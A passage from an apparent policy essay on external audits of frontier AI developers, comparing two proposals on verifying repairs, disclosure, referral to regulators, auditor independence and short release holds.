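Verifying closure means keeping a finding open until someone independent has checked the repair. This is the largest gap in both proposals. Homewood and colleagues would delay actions "until compliant" without saying who decides when that is. Brundage and colleagues allow companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes but don't set out a procedure for closing individual findings, though continuous monitoring might reveal a bad repair.

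Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking a vague commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". To keep a safety case accurate after release, for example, a company might name two employees to monitor it and review its threat model every quarter. A company's internal auditors, who report directly to the board, could check simple repairs like these between outside audits. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, so the outside auditor should still check anything critical.

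The power to publish lets an auditor disclose its conclusion even if the company would rather keep it quiet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor attest that it is fair, with disputes over redactions going to arbitration. Homewood and colleagues leave disclosure to the company, with options ranging from disclosing nothing to publishing a detailed report. Under either approach, the auditor would have to wait for the company to act.

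An auditor can also tell readers whether redactions matter without revealing secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR states that, except where otherwise noted, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Finally, the auditor might refer the case to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues think regulators should receive the full report in some cases, but they don't say which findings should trigger this or whether the auditor could send it if the company objected. Homewood and colleagues see benefits in companies sharing detailed results with governments, but worry that companies may censor themselves if the recipient has links to a regulator. An AI audit contract could avoid leaving the choice to the company by setting a deadline after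 which the auditor must report any critical finding that the developer has neither fixed nor appealed. American securities law has a similar deadline for illegal acts.

### Auditing one's own advice

An auditor with all these powers could end up judging its own work. If it tells a developer to add a second filter and later assesses the safeguards, it can't report that the filter doesn't work without admitting that its advice was bad. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, partly for reasons like this. Homewood and colleagues think a reviewer may also have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer other services, including model evaluations.

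The auditor can best avoid the problem by stating the defect and the test for closing it, and leaving the fix to the developer, as Australia's offshore regulator leaves it to the operator. In the invented example, the auditor said that the evidence didn't support an attack success rate below 1%, and that 299 failed attacks would. The developer could have met that test with a new filter, more training or tighter limits on what users may ask.

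This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a test can be so specific that only one design would pass it, which means the auditor has effectively chosen the fix. The developer should be able to appeal against the test as well as the result. A developer may also build a fix that passes the test and does little else. The auditor can make this harder by announcing the types of attack in advance but keeping the prompts secret. Brundage and colleagues also propose that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

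Auditors should also be allowed to give some advice. An auditor who knows that a common filter has failed at three other companies should be able to say so if its duty of confidentiality allows. Brundage and colleagues expect audit reports to include recommendations for fixing problems. If the developer adopts a design the auditor specifically recommended, a different auditor can check that part. An instruction to switch off a dangerous feature is less of a problem, because the auditor isn't designing anything it will later have to approve.

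### Who should be able to stop a release

A private auditor with the power to stop a release could act quickly because it already knows the evidence. A regulator might take weeks to understand it, and by then the public could be using the model. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the audits themselves.

A private auditor paid by the developer might be afraid to block a product. Brundage and colleagues favour carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, noting that auditors have far less money than developers and might fear a lawsuit even over results they reported in good faith. An auditor that could block a product worth billions would need that protection even more. Without it, the auditor might use its veto only when certain that a safety claim was false, although many refusals concern claims that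 are merely unproven.

A private veto is also hard to justify to the people it affects. Customers could lose a useful product because of a mistake by a firm they didn't choose and can't vote out. A public authority is accountable to courts and elected politicians, and the law can require it to hear both sides. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing while governments set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and handle enforcement. They also see a benefit in not giving any single institution too much control over AI.

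Referral works only if the authority can do something about the model. The attorney general of Illinois can only sue, so if an auditor referred a weak safety case there, the release might still go ahead.

A short hold followed by a referral seems better than either power alone. The developer would agree in its contract that a critical finding, or a refusal to hand over agreed evidence, stops the affected use for perhaps 14 days. The auditor would send its reasons to the authority at once. The authority could extend, change or lift the hold, which would expire if the authority did nothing. The auditor could act more readily on serious doubts because it would be responsible for a brief delay instead of an indefinite ban. The developer could keep testing the model under secure conditions during the hold. Where no authority has the power to extend the hold, the contract could require the developer's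 directors to vote on whether to lift it and publish their reasons, though this would be a much weaker safeguard.

Someone would also have to enforce the contract, and an auditor is unlikely to sue its own client. A large customer has more leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A government could go further and suspend its purchases while a critical finding remains open. This would give its suppliers a good reason to respect the hold, but it would do little to restrain a developer that doesn't sell to the government or that uses its most dangerous model only internally.
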